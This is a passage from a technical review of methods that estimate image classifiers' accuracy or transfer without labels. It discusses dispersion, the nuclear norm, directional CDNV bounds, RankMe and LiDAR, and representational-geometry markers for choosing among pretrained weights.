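Corruptions are synthetic, and a new hospital or a new style of picture may change the representations in other ways. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues report good results for dispersion on three datasets with natural shifts, after normalizing the representations. Some of the same researchers later reported much lower figures for the same method in two papers, *MANO* and *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (both Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024). The table gives average R² over the same three kinds of network. The last column covers MaNo, a newer method that uses the network's class scores instead of its representations.

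| Dataset | What changes | Dispersion, 2023 (normalized) | Dispersion, 2024 | MaNo, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Photo, painting, cartoon or sketch | 0.855 | 0.338 | 0.891 |
| Office-Home | Style of picture | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.854 |
| Office-31 | Source of the pictures | 0.836 | 0.622 | not reported |
| DomainNet | Style of picture | not reported | 0.069 | 0.899 |
| RxRx1 | Batch of the cell experiment | not reported | 0.801 | 0.977 |
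| Camelyon17 | Hospital | not reported | 0.334 | not reported |

Normalization probably explains most of the gap between the two dispersion columns, because the other methods' figures on these datasets are nearly the same in the 2023 and 2024 papers. The size of the gap depended on the network. On PACS, the R² for ResNet18 was 0.843 in 2023 and 0.832 in 2024, but for ResNet50 it fell from 0.827 to 0.073.

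Differences in the overall scale of the representations could be the reason. On Office-31 and Office-Home, the researchers trained a separate network on each kind of picture and tested it on the others. They therefore compared representations from different networks, which may differ in scale for reasons unrelated to accuracy. This problem doesn't arise with corrupted images, because all the test sets go through one network.

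Some of these figures also rest on very little data. For Camelyon17, dispersion had an R² of 0.992 with ResNet18 and 0.012 with ResNet50. Every rank correlation reported for a single network on this dataset is either 0.5 or 1, which suggests there were only three test sets. With three points, either R² could easily arise by chance.

A line fitted to one set of corruptions may not hold for another. *MANO* describes a test in which the researchers fitted a line to ImageNet-C and applied it to newer ImageNet photographs with ten new kinds of corruption. For dispersion, the old and new test sets followed different trends, so the old line would have produced systematic errors on the new data, however high the R² on each set separately.

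### Ranking networks without labels

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods, including dispersion, on 29 shifted datasets. It reversed the original question by fixing the test data and ranking many networks with different architectures, starting weights or random seeds. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true accuracy for some of the datasets. "Agreement" estimates accuracy from how often different networks make the same prediction, and the nuclear norm is computed from a network's output probabilities.

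| Test data | What changes | Dispersion | Nuclear norm | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.903 | 0.934 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet-C (highest severity) | Corruption | 0.581 | 0.596 | 0.933 |
| ImageNet-R | Style | 0.232 | 0.325 | 0.926 |
| VLCS | Source of the photographs | 0.145 | −0.036 | 0.777 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.747 | 0.632 | −0.637 |
| CivilComments (text) | Demographic groups mentioned | −0.850 | −0.779 | 0.818 |

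Yu and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.7 as the mark of an effective method. Dispersion passed this threshold on only seven of the 29 datasets, while agreement passed it on 20. On CivilComments, dispersion ranked the networks in almost the reverse order. Its correlation also dropped from CIFAR-10-C to ImageNet-C, which shows that it may not work well even on corrupted images when it compares different networks. This is expected of a score that depends on scale.

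No method worked everywhere, and Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods suit synthetic corruptions but are unreliable on natural shifts. The worst results came from datasets with strong spurious correlations. On CelebA, for example, networks tend to classify blond men as not blond with high confidence, so a score that rises with confidence will overrate these networks.

### Methods that use the outputs

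Most of the newer methods use the network's outputs. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 of them in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, and none uses the final-layer representations directly. They argue that an accurate network should be confident about individual images and also spread its predictions over the classes. They call this second property dispersity, which is different from the dispersion score.

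The nuclear norm combines the two. To compute it, one puts the output probabilities in a matrix with a row for each image and a column for each class, adds up the singular values, and divides by the largest possible sum. With two classes, the result is 1 if the network assigns half the images to each class, all with probability 1. It is 0.71 if the network assigns every image to the same class with probability 1, and 0.5 if it gives both classes equal probability for every image.

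Deng and colleagues fixed the network and varied the test set. The nuclear norm had an average R² of 0.984 over four groups of mostly corrupted test sets, and real-world test sets fell close to the line fitted on synthetic ones. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had less than 0.4 times as many images as the most common one, since even a perfect network would then spread its predictions unevenly across classes.

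One likely advantage of outputs over representations is that spread in directions the classifier ignores can't affect them.

Results for ranking networks are much less consistent. On ImageNet-R, Deng and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.942 for the nuclear norm, while Yu and colleagues report 0.325 for the same method and the same test images. The difference is probably due to which networks each study ranked. Yu and colleagues ranked 109 networks from one public collection, and Deng and colleagues ranked 180 from another, along with 90 models that match images with text. A method's score in one of these comparisons is therefore weak evidence of how well it will rank a different set of networks.

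Work from 2026 continues in this direction. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, adjust the network's confidence separately for each class, so that common classes don't distort the estimate for rare ones. *Learning to Evaluate* (2026) describes an evaluator that is trained on many networks of known accuracy and then estimates the accuracy of unseen ones. Researchers now use dispersion mainly as a baseline for newer methods.

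A better score would still need assumptions about the shift. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that, for an arbitrary classifier, unlabelled test data determine accuracy only if those assumptions also determine how the new inputs should be labelled. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most methods assume the inputs change while the relation between input and label stays the same.

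Dispersion can fail to predict accuracy even when that assumption holds. Swapping the backgrounds of the cows and camels satisfies the assumption, since a cow on sand is still a cow. The network that relies on background then gets every prediction wrong, but its dispersion is as high as it was on the training data. Its nuclear norm is also as high if the network remains equally confident.

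## Self-supervised networks

A self-supervised network trains on images without class labels, so nothing in its training directly rewards tight classes. Its classes usually look loose when measured by CDNV, yet a simple classifier on its frozen representations often does well with few labelled examples. This seems to contradict the clustering hypothesis. Luthra and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem lies in CDNV, which counts spread in directions that don't affect the classifier.

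### Training without labels

Self-supervised methods build a training task from the images. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR make two altered versions, or views, of each image by cropping it or changing its colours. The network learns to give the two views similar representations and to give views of different images dissimilar ones. VICReg also makes the representations of the two views similar, but it prevents all representations from becoming the same by maintaining the variance of each feature and reducing the correlations between features. A masked autoencoder (MAE) hides three quarters of each image and learns to fill in the missing parts.

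Contrastive methods and VICReg discard their projector after training, so the encoder's output serves as the final-layer representation.

*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (Luthra, Yang and Galanti, 2025) explains why contrastive training groups images by class. It compares a contrastive loss with a version that uses labels to avoid pushing apart images of the same class. With C equally common classes, the two losses differ by at most log(1 + e²/(C − 1)), which is 0.60 for 10 classes and 0.07 for 100. The difference is small with 100 classes because only about 1% of the images pushed away from a given image belong to its class.

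If the representations could take any values, minimizing the version with labels would collapse them completely. Minimizing the version without labels can't do this, because completely collapsed representations would contain only the class labels, which that loss never uses. The 2025 paper also acknowledges that two networks with similar losses may have different representations. On mini-ImageNet, a nearest-centre classifier with 100 labelled examples per class reached 69.0% accuracy on representations trained without labels and 79.8% on those trained with them.

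### Variance along the line between two centres

A nearest-centre classifier chooses between two classes by where an example falls along the line joining their centres, which Luthra and colleagues call the decision axis. If u is the vector of length 1 that points from μ₁ to μ₂, then for examples of class 1

directional CDNV = (average of (u·(h(x) − μ₁))²) / ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

The numerator is the variance of class 1 along the axis. Examples of class 2 have their own value, which may differ.

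Suppose two classes each have a variance of 1 in every one of 100 dimensions, and their centres are 10 units apart. The total variance of each class is 100, so the CDNV is (100 + 100) / (2 × 100) = 1, which would normally count as very loose. But the variance along the line between the centres is 1, so the directional CDNV is 1/100 = 0.01. The boundary midway between the centres is 5 standard deviations from each, so if the classes are Gaussian, fewer than one example in a million crosses it.

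The ordinary CDNV would be 2 with the 2026 paper's normalization and 1 with the 2025 paper's, which divides the variance of a single class by the squared distance. The directional CDNV is 0.01 with both.

When a class spreads equally in every direction, as here, its directional CDNV is its CDNV divided by the number of dimensions. This is why Galanti and colleagues derived a much lower limit for spherical classes than for classes in general. The directional CDNV doesn't require spherical classes, because it uses the relevant variance directly instead of an estimate based on the total.

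### The bound on few-shot error

The classifier estimates each centre from m labelled examples. For an example of class 1, the margin is its squared distance from the estimated centre of class 2 minus its squared distance from the estimated centre of class 1. The classifier makes a mistake when the margin is negative. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance of a mistake is at most the variance of the margin divided by the square of its average.

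The margin varies because examples differ in their position along the axis and because the estimated centres are slightly wrong. These two contributions are uncorrelated, so their variances add. For two classes with equal variance, Luthra and colleagues obtain

error ≤ 4D + (√E₁ + √E₂ + √E₃)²

where D is the directional CDNV, averaged over the two classes. The other terms depend on the ordinary CDNV, written V and normalized as in the 2026 paper:

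- E₁ = (4V² + V)/m. Errors in the centres tilt the boundary, so spread in other directions begins to matter.
- E₂ = V/m. Errors in the centres also shift the boundary along the axis.
- E₃ = (Θ + 2(m − 1)V²)/m³. Here Θ depends on the fourth power of the examples' distances from their centres, so it is large when a class has extreme outliers.

If the variances differ, the bound also includes a correction that disappears as m grows. With more than two classes, the bound adds up the limits for each class paired with every other class. The theorem is stated for at least ten labelled examples per class.

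For the example in 100 dimensions, with Gaussian classes, the bound works out as follows:

| Labelled examples per class | 4D | Terms from estimating the centres | Limit on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4.25 | 4.29 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |

The older bound, which uses only the ordinary CDNV, never falls below 16 in this example. But the new bound still depends heavily on the ordinary CDNV when labelled examples are scarce. It guarantees better accuracy than guessing only with about 80 or more examples per class, although the actual error for these Gaussian classes would be below 0.01% with only ten.

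Even with unlimited examples, the bound is loose because it must hold for classes of any shape. Suppose 3.8% of a class lies exactly on the boundary, 5 units towards the rival, and the rest lies 0.2 units the other way. The variance along the axis is still 1, but up to 3.8% of the examples are misclassified. Luthra and colleagues use this kind of example to prove that no bound based only on this variance can have a factor smaller than 4. A tighter bound would need an assumption about outliers.

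### What happens during pretraining

Luthra and colleagues trained networks from scratch with SimCLR, VICReg, MAE and DINOv2 for 1,000 epochs on mini-ImageNet. In DINOv2, a student network learns to match a teacher network whose weights are a running average of the student's. During training, the directional CDNV fell from roughly 0.5–2 to about 0.03–0.125. The ordinary CDNV fell only modestly, and in some runs it rose for a while. Variance along the decision axes shrank quickly, while much remained in other directions.

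They also grouped the 100 classes into ten broader ones, such as birds, dogs and marine life. The directional CDNV fell much more than the ordinary CDNV for both the broad and the narrow classes.

A directional CDNV of 0.03–0.125 is low enough to be useful but far from collapse. Even with unlimited labelled examples, the corresponding upper bound on two-class error ranges from about 12% to 50%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

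To test the bound itself, they used public encoders, including DINOv2, CLIP and SigLIP (which, like CLIP, matches images with text). They picked two mini-ImageNet classes at random, estimated each class's centre from m examples, and measured nearest-centre error on test images, repeating this five times. They report that their bound closely tracked the measured error and fell below 0.5 at moderate values of m, whereas the bound from the 2025 paper stayed above 0.5.

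These tests provide little evidence about out-of-distribution transfer. Mini-ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, and the encoders trained only on images had been trained on ImageNet without its labels, so the tests introduced new labels but no new kinds of image. CLIP and SigLIP were trained on other collections of images and text, so they provide a somewhat stronger test. The tasks also had only two classes, and the bound gets looser as classes are added.

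### Many tasks in one representation

The same geometry helps explain how one network can be used for many tasks. Suppose a set of pictures shows circles and squares, each equally often red or blue. The centres for circles and squares are 10 units apart, and so are the centres for red and blue. Let c be the cosine of the angle between the shape axis and the colour axis.

If c is the cosine of the angle between the two axes, changing a circle from red to blue also moves it 10c units along the shape axis. This gives the circles a variance of at least 25c² along that axis, so the directional CDNV for shape is at least 25c²/100 = c²/4. A directional CDNV of 0.01 therefore requires c to be at most 0.2, which means the axes are at least 78 degrees apart.

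Luthra and colleagues prove this for any two independent tasks with equally common classes. If task 1 has a directional CDNV of D₁, task 2 has K₂ classes, and the distances between the relevant pairs of centres are d₁ and d₂, then

|c| ≤ (d₁/d₂) √(2 K₂ D₁)

Swapping the two tasks gives a second limit of the same form, and the smaller limit applies. They also trained a ResNet-18 on synthetic images that varied independently in colour, background, shape and size. The axes for different factors overlapped substantially before training and became nearly perpendicular during it.

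A versatile representation of this kind must have a high CDNV. Suppose a network encodes ten independent yes-or-no properties along ten perpendicular axes. The two class centres on each axis are 10 units apart, and there is no other variation. For any one property, the other nine each add 25 to the within-class variance, so the CDNV is 225/100 = 2.25. The directional CDNV is zero, and a nearest-centre classifier with the right centres makes no mistakes on any of the ten tasks. Reducing one task's CDNV to zero by tightening its classes would erase the other nine properties.

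The result about angles depends on the tasks being independent. If every cow in the training images stands on grass and every camel on sand, labelling the images by animal or by background divides them into the same two groups. The two tasks then have the same axis, however small the directional CDNV is.

### Why an explanation is not a forecast

Directional CDNV supports a narrower version of the clustering hypothesis. A representation can transfer well even if its classes are loosely clustered overall, provided they are tightly clustered in the directions the target task uses. But finding those directions requires target labels, so directional CDNV, like target CDNV, is of little use for predicting transfer in advance.

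Determining which tasks a representation suits requires target labels. A network may encode ten properties perfectly but not an eleventh, so that the two class centres for the eleventh coincide. Measuring a low directional CDNV on the first ten tasks would not reveal this failure.

Directional CDNV can also be high when a linear probe would work well, because the probe's boundary doesn't have to be perpendicular to the line between the class centres. For example, if two classes form long parallel streaks, with one shifted lengthwise relative to the other, directional CDNV can be large even though a linear boundary separates them perfectly. The bound still holds for the best possible linear classifier, which is at least as good as the nearest-centre rule.

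### Measures that need no labels

Researchers who train self-supervised networks often want to compare training runs before they have any labels. The best-known measure for this is RankMe, which Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*, designed to estimate how many dimensions a representation really uses. It starts from the singular values of the matrix of representations, which record how much the data extend in each of a set of perpendicular directions. If pₖ is the k-th singular value divided by their sum, then

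RankMe = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ)

Four equal singular values give a RankMe of 4. If one of the four accounts for 97% of their sum and the others for 1% each, RankMe is about 1.2.

Garrido and colleagues reason that a linear probe can't add dimensions that the representation lacks, so too low a rank limits what the probe can learn. They trained 110 networks with five methods and tested them on ImageNet and ten other datasets. They computed RankMe, an estimate of rank, from the projector's output on the training images. Choosing training settings by RankMe instead of by labelled ImageNet accuracy lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on average. The largest drop in one comparison came from choosing a temperature for DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Average accuracy on the other datasets was 52.6% instead of 55.6%.

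The RankMe paper describes high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good performance, and recommends using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method. For example, adding random noise to 90 unused dimensions of a representation that encodes ten properties would raise its RankMe score without making it more useful.

Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) try to discount such noise in *LiDAR*. They treat each image as a class whose members are its altered views. They then measure the spread between images relative to the spread among views of the same image, and compute the effective rank of the result. This resembles directional CDNV in that it gives less weight to directions in which views of one image vary. But it counts differences between two dogs as useful, whether or not they help with the target task.

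The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between each measure and linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. The correlation is 1 if the measure ranks the networks perfectly and about 0 if the measure is uninformative. I-JEPA and data2vec predict the representation of hidden parts of the input.

| Training method | RankMe | RankMe on altered views | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-JEPA, settings varied one at a time | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
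| I-JEPA, settings chosen at random | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| data2vec | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.55 |
| SimCLR | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| VICReg | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

LiDAR usually did better, but Thilak and colleagues also found cases where it correlated negatively with accuracy, particularly for VICReg with high-dimensional projector outputs.

*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) reports a broader test on 260 public vision networks. The study computed RankMe on the encoder's output, since public models rarely include the projector. Across all the networks, RankMe's rank correlation with linear accuracy was between 0.09 and 0.46 on six datasets. Within a single family of architectures, the correlation was much stronger, and it was statistically significant in 23 of 24 comparisons.

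Network size may account for much of RankMe's success. When Arputharaj and colleagues divided RankMe by the number of dimensions, only one of the 24 comparisons still showed a significant positive correlation. Larger networks in a family often have more dimensions and higher accuracy, so RankMe could rank them well by reflecting only their size.

The next table covers the minority of these networks, 32 in all, that were trained without labels. Self-Cluster measures how tightly all the representations bunch together, regardless of class. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, estimated from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours.

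| Measure | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | Food | Flowers | Scenes | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Self-Cluster | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.91 | −0.89 | −0.63 | −0.25 |
| Intrinsic dimension | −0.69 | −0.46 | −0.73 | −0.88 | −0.52 | 0.28 |

Self-supervised networks whose representations were less clustered overall tended to be more accurate on most of the datasets. Self-Cluster was uninformative for networks trained with labels. On the satellite images, which are the least like ordinary photographs, the two best measures had no significant relationship with accuracy. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 32 networks.

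*Rethinking JEPA* (2025) studies video networks in which a student learns to predict the representations of a frozen teacher. It reports that the teacher's RankMe also failed to predict how well the student would do on later tasks, and so did the teacher's loss.

### When the measures improve and the network gets worse

The training loss is another possible marker. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) introduced a self-supervised method whose loss, after an adjustment for one of the method's settings, had a rank correlation of nearly 99% with linear-probe accuracy. The paper compared networks trained with different settings, so it doesn't establish whether the loss can also be used to detect when a single run has begun to deteriorate.

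Kakati (2026), in *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, tested this with a reduced version of the same method. The synthetic training images depended on three known factors, two for shape and one for overall intensity. At each checkpoint, Kakati fit a linear model to predict the factors from the frozen representation and measured its R² on new images.

In nine of ten runs with the default settings, R² rose, then dropped sharply and never returned to its peak. Meanwhile the loss kept falling and RankMe rose. Across settings where only some runs declined, the declining runs scored better than the others on eight of eleven label-free measures after the drop. Choosing a checkpoint by the loss, RankMe or LiDAR gave an R² a median of 0.21 below the best checkpoint's, no better than always taking the last one. Standard methods for detecting sudden changes caught at most 9 of 26 declines within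 ten epochs.

In the runs that Kakati examined closely, the network lost one combination of the three factors, while two other combinations remained almost perfectly readable. A measure of the whole representation can easily miss such a loss, because variance in other directions can grow at the same time. Measuring the affected direction would reveal the loss, but finding that direction required using the known factors as labels.

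The decline may be uncommon in practice. Kakati used small networks and a single image generator. Only three of ten runs declined with one setting raised to the value Balestriero and LeCun recommend, and masked autoencoders trained on the same images did not decline. But in the three runs that declined at the recommended setting, the loss still fell and RankMe still rose.

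## Choosing among pretrained image models

Public libraries often offer several sets of weights for the same architecture, and people starting a new task usually pick the set with the highest ImageNet accuracy. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) tested whether the geometry of the training classes' representations is a better guide. Their paper is the most direct test of whether final-layer geometry predicts transfer, because they computed every geometric marker from in-distribution data, compared finished networks, and measured transfer to new classes.

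Networks transferred worse when the examples within each class varied in fewer directions. The tightness of class clustering, as measured by NC1, predicted transfer much less reliably.

### The number of dimensions needed to separate classes

The paper calls the cloud of final-layer representations for one class an object manifold. It fills in each cloud by taking its convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the points.

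Chou and colleagues measure how separable these shapes are with a framework called GLUE (geometry linked to untangling efficiency). The idea is to project two of the shapes onto a random subspace with fewer dimensions, much as an object casts a shadow on a wall. If the shapes are compact and far apart, their projections will usually stay separate even in a few dimensions. The critical number of neurons, N_crit, is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary still separates the projections at least half the time. A lower N_crit means the classes are easier to separate.

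GLUE can also compute N_crit without trying out projections. It draws many random directions and finds, for each one, the point in each shape that matters most for placing a boundary. These anchor points work like the support vectors of a support vector machine, a classifier whose boundary depends only on the examples nearest to it. The average of a class's anchor points serves as its centre, and three quantities describe how the anchor points vary:

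- Effective dimension, D, is roughly the number of independent directions in which the anchor points deviate from their centre.
- Effective radius, R, is the size of those deviations relative to the length of the centre vector.
- Effective utility, Ψ, is the share of N_crit that comes from variation within classes. It lies between 0 and 1.

For P classes, the three combine into

N_crit = P · D / (Ψ · (1 + 1/R²))

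The table shows what happens with two classes when one quantity is halved and the others stay fixed. In a real network, these quantities usually change together.

| Case | D | R | Ψ | N_crit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1 | 0.90 | 11.1 |
| Half the dimension | 5 | 1 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| Half the radius | 10 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 4.4 |
| Half the utility | 10 | 1 | 0.45 | 22.2 |

The formula is exact because GLUE defines utility, Ψ, as the fraction of N_crit due to within-class variation, which contributes P·D/(1 + 1/R²). If the radius shrinks to 0.1 while the dimension stays at 10, this contribution is 20/101 for two classes, or about 0.2. Separating even two single points with randomly assigned labels takes about one dimension, so N_crit is at least about 1 and Ψ can't be much above 0.2. Shrinking the classes further would hardly make them easier to separate, so Chou and colleagues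 interpret low utility as a sign of excessive compression.

Effective dimension is not a measure of tightness. Suppose one class has a variance of 4 along a single direction, and another has the same total variance spread evenly over 100 directions. Given the same distance to a rival class with the same variance, both have the same CDNV. A simpler measure of dimension, the participation ratio, is 1 for the first class and 100 for the second. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of a class along its principal directions, then

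participation ratio = (Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

Unlike effective dimension, the participation ratio gives every example equal weight, regardless of whether it matters for the boundary.

### Networks trained on CIFAR-10

Chou and colleagues trained networks from scratch on CIFAR-10 to find out which markers correlate with transfer. They used five architectures, each with two optimizers (SGD and AdamW), four learning rates, four weight decay strengths and three random seeds. They also trained ResNets and VGGs of other sizes with SGD. Every network's accuracy was above 99% on the training images and between 88% and 95% on the test images.

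They then froze the networks and fitted linear probes on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. For two architectures, they also fitted probes on ImageNet pictures shrunk to CIFAR size. This gave 16 combinations of architecture, optimizer and target dataset. Within each, they computed the Pearson correlation across the networks between each marker and probe accuracy.

The table summarizes the 16 correlations for eight of the markers, with values from the conference poster by Chou and colleagues. The markers come from CIFAR-10 test images. Numerical rank is the number of directions in which a class's variance is at least 0.1% of its largest variance.

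| Marker | Lowest correlation | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective dimension | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Effective utility | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Participation ratio | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Average distance within classes | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Numerical rank | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| NC1 | −0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Effective radius | −0.93 | −0.33 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 test accuracy | −0.96 | −0.11 | 0.76 |

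Effective dimension and utility correlated positively with transfer in every combination, with correlations of at least 0.62. One sentence on the poster states the opposite relationship, but the correlations on the poster agree with the paper. Markers computed from the training images gave similar results. An earlier workshop version, *Finding Fingerprints of Out-Of-Distribution Failures from In-Distribution Geometry*, also reports that compressed classes were associated with poor transfer.

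The two successful markers, utility and dimension, affect N_crit in opposite ways. Higher utility makes the training classes easier to separate, but higher dimension makes them harder. Good transfer therefore didn't simply follow from well-separated training classes.

Simpler measures of dimension usually did nearly as well as effective dimension. The participation ratio had a similar median correlation, but its correlation dropped to 0.24 for VGG19 and 0.20 for EfficientNet when trained with AdamW. Numerical rank, which research on the tunnel effect had used to compare layers, was a fairly good predictor in most cases, but its correlation was only 0.30 for VGG19 with SGD.

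The sign of NC1's correlation with transfer depended on the optimizer. With SGD, networks with looser clusters transferred better in all 11 combinations, although the correlation ranged from 0.07 to 0.89. With AdamW, networks with tighter clusters transferred better in three of the five combinations. Effective radius correlated negatively with transfer in all five AdamW combinations, meaning that networks whose classes were smaller relative to their centres transferred better. Someone who chose an AdamW network for its loose clusters, based on the SGD results, would often choose the wrong one.

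Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted transfer even less consistently. Among the VGG19 networks trained with SGD, those with higher test accuracy almost always transferred worse (a correlation of −0.96 on CIFAR-100). With AdamW, test accuracy correlated positively with transfer for all five architectures.

These correlations are based on 48 networks, with three random seeds for each of 16 combinations of learning rate and weight decay. Networks that differ only in seed are probably similar, so the 48 may provide little more evidence than 16 would, and the reported significance is probably overstated. Learning rate and weight decay can also affect both geometry and transfer, so effective dimension could partly reflect the learning rate, which anyone who trained the network already knows. To guard against this problem, the organizers of the 2020 contest on predicting generalization checked whether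 an entry added information once some training settings were known. Chou and colleagues don't report such a check.

### No carry-over to corrupted images

When Chou and colleagues tested the same kind of networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the relation between dimension and transfer did not hold. Accuracy on ordinary test images was the best predictor, though it sometimes failed. The geometric patterns also varied with the type of corruption, such as noise, fog or lower contrast.

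This difference makes sense because variation within the old classes, such as differences between kinds of truck, may help a probe separate new classes. With corrupted images, the network keeps its original classifier and classes, so this variation has no new use. Low-dimensional representations are at most a warning that a network may transfer poorly to new classes, and a network with higher-dimensional representations could still do badly on foggy images.

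### Older and newer ImageNet weights

Chou and colleagues then applied the markers to 20 architectures from the PyTorch library, each with two sets of weights. They call the sets v1 and v2, and v2 always has the higher ImageNet accuracy. The test went as follows:

1. Draw two ImageNet classes at random, take 50 images of each, and compute D and Ψ from the final-layer representations. Repeat this 100 times and average.
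2. Predict that one set of weights will transfer better if both its D and its Ψ are higher by more than the combined standard errors. Otherwise, give no verdict.
3. Fit linear probes for both sets on nine datasets, including flowers, food, car models, aircraft and skin lesions, and see which set does better on each.

The direction of the prediction came from the CIFAR-10 experiments, so this was a test on new networks and new data. The table shows seven of the pairs. In cells with an arrow, v1 comes first and v2 second.

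| Architecture | D | Ψ | ImageNet accuracy | Probe, car models | Probe, aircraft | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RegNet_X 1.6GF | 11.35 → 9.19 | 0.935 → 0.908 | 77.0% → 79.7% | 54.0% → 40.5% | 40.4% → 23.0% | 8 of 9 |
| MobileNetV3 | 13.07 → 10.06 | 0.956 → 0.924 | 74.0% → 75.3% | 53.3% → 50.0% | 41.6% → 34.9% | 7 of 9 |
| ResNet-152 | 9.48 → 9.14 | 0.920 → 0.910 | 78.3% → 82.3% | 48.0% → 40.6% | 35.5% → 23.2% | 7 of 9 |
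| WideResNet-50 | 9.19 → 10.59 | 0.914 → 0.925 | 78.5% → 81.6% | 42.3% → 47.5% | 27.6% → 28.0% | 8 of 9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 9.56 → 8.86 | 0.956 → 0.928 | 81.9% → 85.3% | 80.0% → 77.9% | 43.1% → 50.1% | 7 of 9 |
| ViT-L/16 | 9.56 → 6.49 | 0.947 → 0.888 | 85.1% → 88.1% | 84.2% → 87.2% | 45.5% → 55.8% | 4 of 9 |
| ViT-H/14 | 9.89 → 8.32 | 0.946 → 0.907 | 85.7% → 88.6% | 85.5% → 88.9% | 46.9% → 55.2% | 1 of 9 |

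Overall, the markers were right in 92 of 126 comparisons, or 73.02%. The paper contrasts this with 37.22% for choosing the weights with higher ImageNet accuracy.

The two percentages seem to cover different sets of networks. The 126 comparisons come from the 14 pairs in the paper's table, but 37.22% matches 67 out of 180, the number of comparisons that all 20 pairs would give. On the 14 pairs alone, ImageNet accuracy was right in 40 comparisons, or 32%, with one tie, so the gap is larger than the paper reports.

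The paper's text also says that the markers gave a verdict on 15 pairs, one more than its table lists. The missing pair appears to be a ResNeXt on the poster, where the markers were right on five of nine datasets. Including it lowers the total slightly, to 97 of 135, or 71.9%. (Two rows also seem to carry the wrong names. Judging by the accuracies in PyTorch's *Models and pre-trained weights*, the RegNet_Y 8GF in the paper is a RegNet_X 8GF, and the ResNeXt-101 on the poster is a ResNeXt-50.)

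### A simpler rule almost as good

Choosing by ImageNet accuracy is a poor baseline here, because the opposite rule works well. Always choosing v1, the model with lower ImageNet accuracy, would have been right in 85 of the 126 comparisons (67%) without measuring any geometry. The markers were right in only seven more, all from WideResNet, the one pair where they favoured v2.

One rule may work for so many pairs because most of the pairs of convolutional networks seem to compare the same two training recipes on different architectures. According to release notes for PyTorch's vision library, in a copy hosted by Safety CLI, the refreshed weights came from a new recipe developed on ResNet-50. If that recipe happens to both lower dimension and harm linear probes, the markers will repeatedly look right. Chou and colleagues mention label smoothing as one possible ingredient of the newer weights,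 and in experiments by Kornblith and colleagues, label smoothing tightened the clusters and lowered probe accuracy on car models.

The recipe can't fully explain transfer, because its effect varied with the markers. The next table, which includes the ResNeXt, groups the pairs by their marker results. The middle row is based on the assumptions that the 37.22% covers all 20 pairs and that no unlisted comparison was a tie.

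| Set favoured by the markers | Pairs | Comparisons won by v1 |
|---|---|---|
| v1 | 14 | 71% |
| Neither | 5 | about 49% |
| v2 | 1 | 11% |

This is better evidence for the markers than the overall score is. Neither set did better when their geometry was similar, and v2 did better almost everywhere when the geometry favoured it. But the last row covers only one architecture, and the five pairs in the middle could differ from the rest in other ways.

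The markers' success also varied by target dataset. In the paper's 14 pairs, they were right every time on food, but only seven times on photographs of places and four times on breeds of cats and dogs, where ImageNet accuracy was right 11 times. Kornblith and colleagues had already found the breeds dataset to be an exception, since most of its breeds are also ImageNet classes. The markers are meant for new classes, so they shouldn't be expected to work there.

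The score also counts every win equally, regardless of margin. On RegNet_X 1.6GF, v1 was 17 points better on aircraft, while its only win on WideResNet-50 was by 0.03 points, on skin lesions.

Other markers did about as well as D and Ψ together, and some did slightly better. NC1, numerical rank, participation ratio and average within-class distance, used singly or in pairs, were right 62% to 76% of the time. Each marker leaves different model pairs undecided, so these percentages aren't strictly comparable. Always choosing v1 would have been right in about 62% of all 180 comparisons, so the weakest markers may have been no better than that rule.

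The choice of weights also matters less if the user retrains the whole network. When Chou and colleagues fine-tuned both sets on flowers and car models, both reached similar accuracy, although v1 sometimes learned faster at first.

### Why the large transformers went the other way

The markers predicted correctly in 80 of 99 comparisons for convolutional networks but only 12 of 27 for vision transformers. In ViT-L, dimension dropped by 3.07 from v1 to v2, more than in any other pair, yet v2 transferred better on five datasets. In ViT-H, v2 transferred better than v1 on seven datasets and tied on one. Its largest gain was on iNaturalist, a collection of plants, animals and fungi, where accuracy rose from 59.6% to 69.8%.

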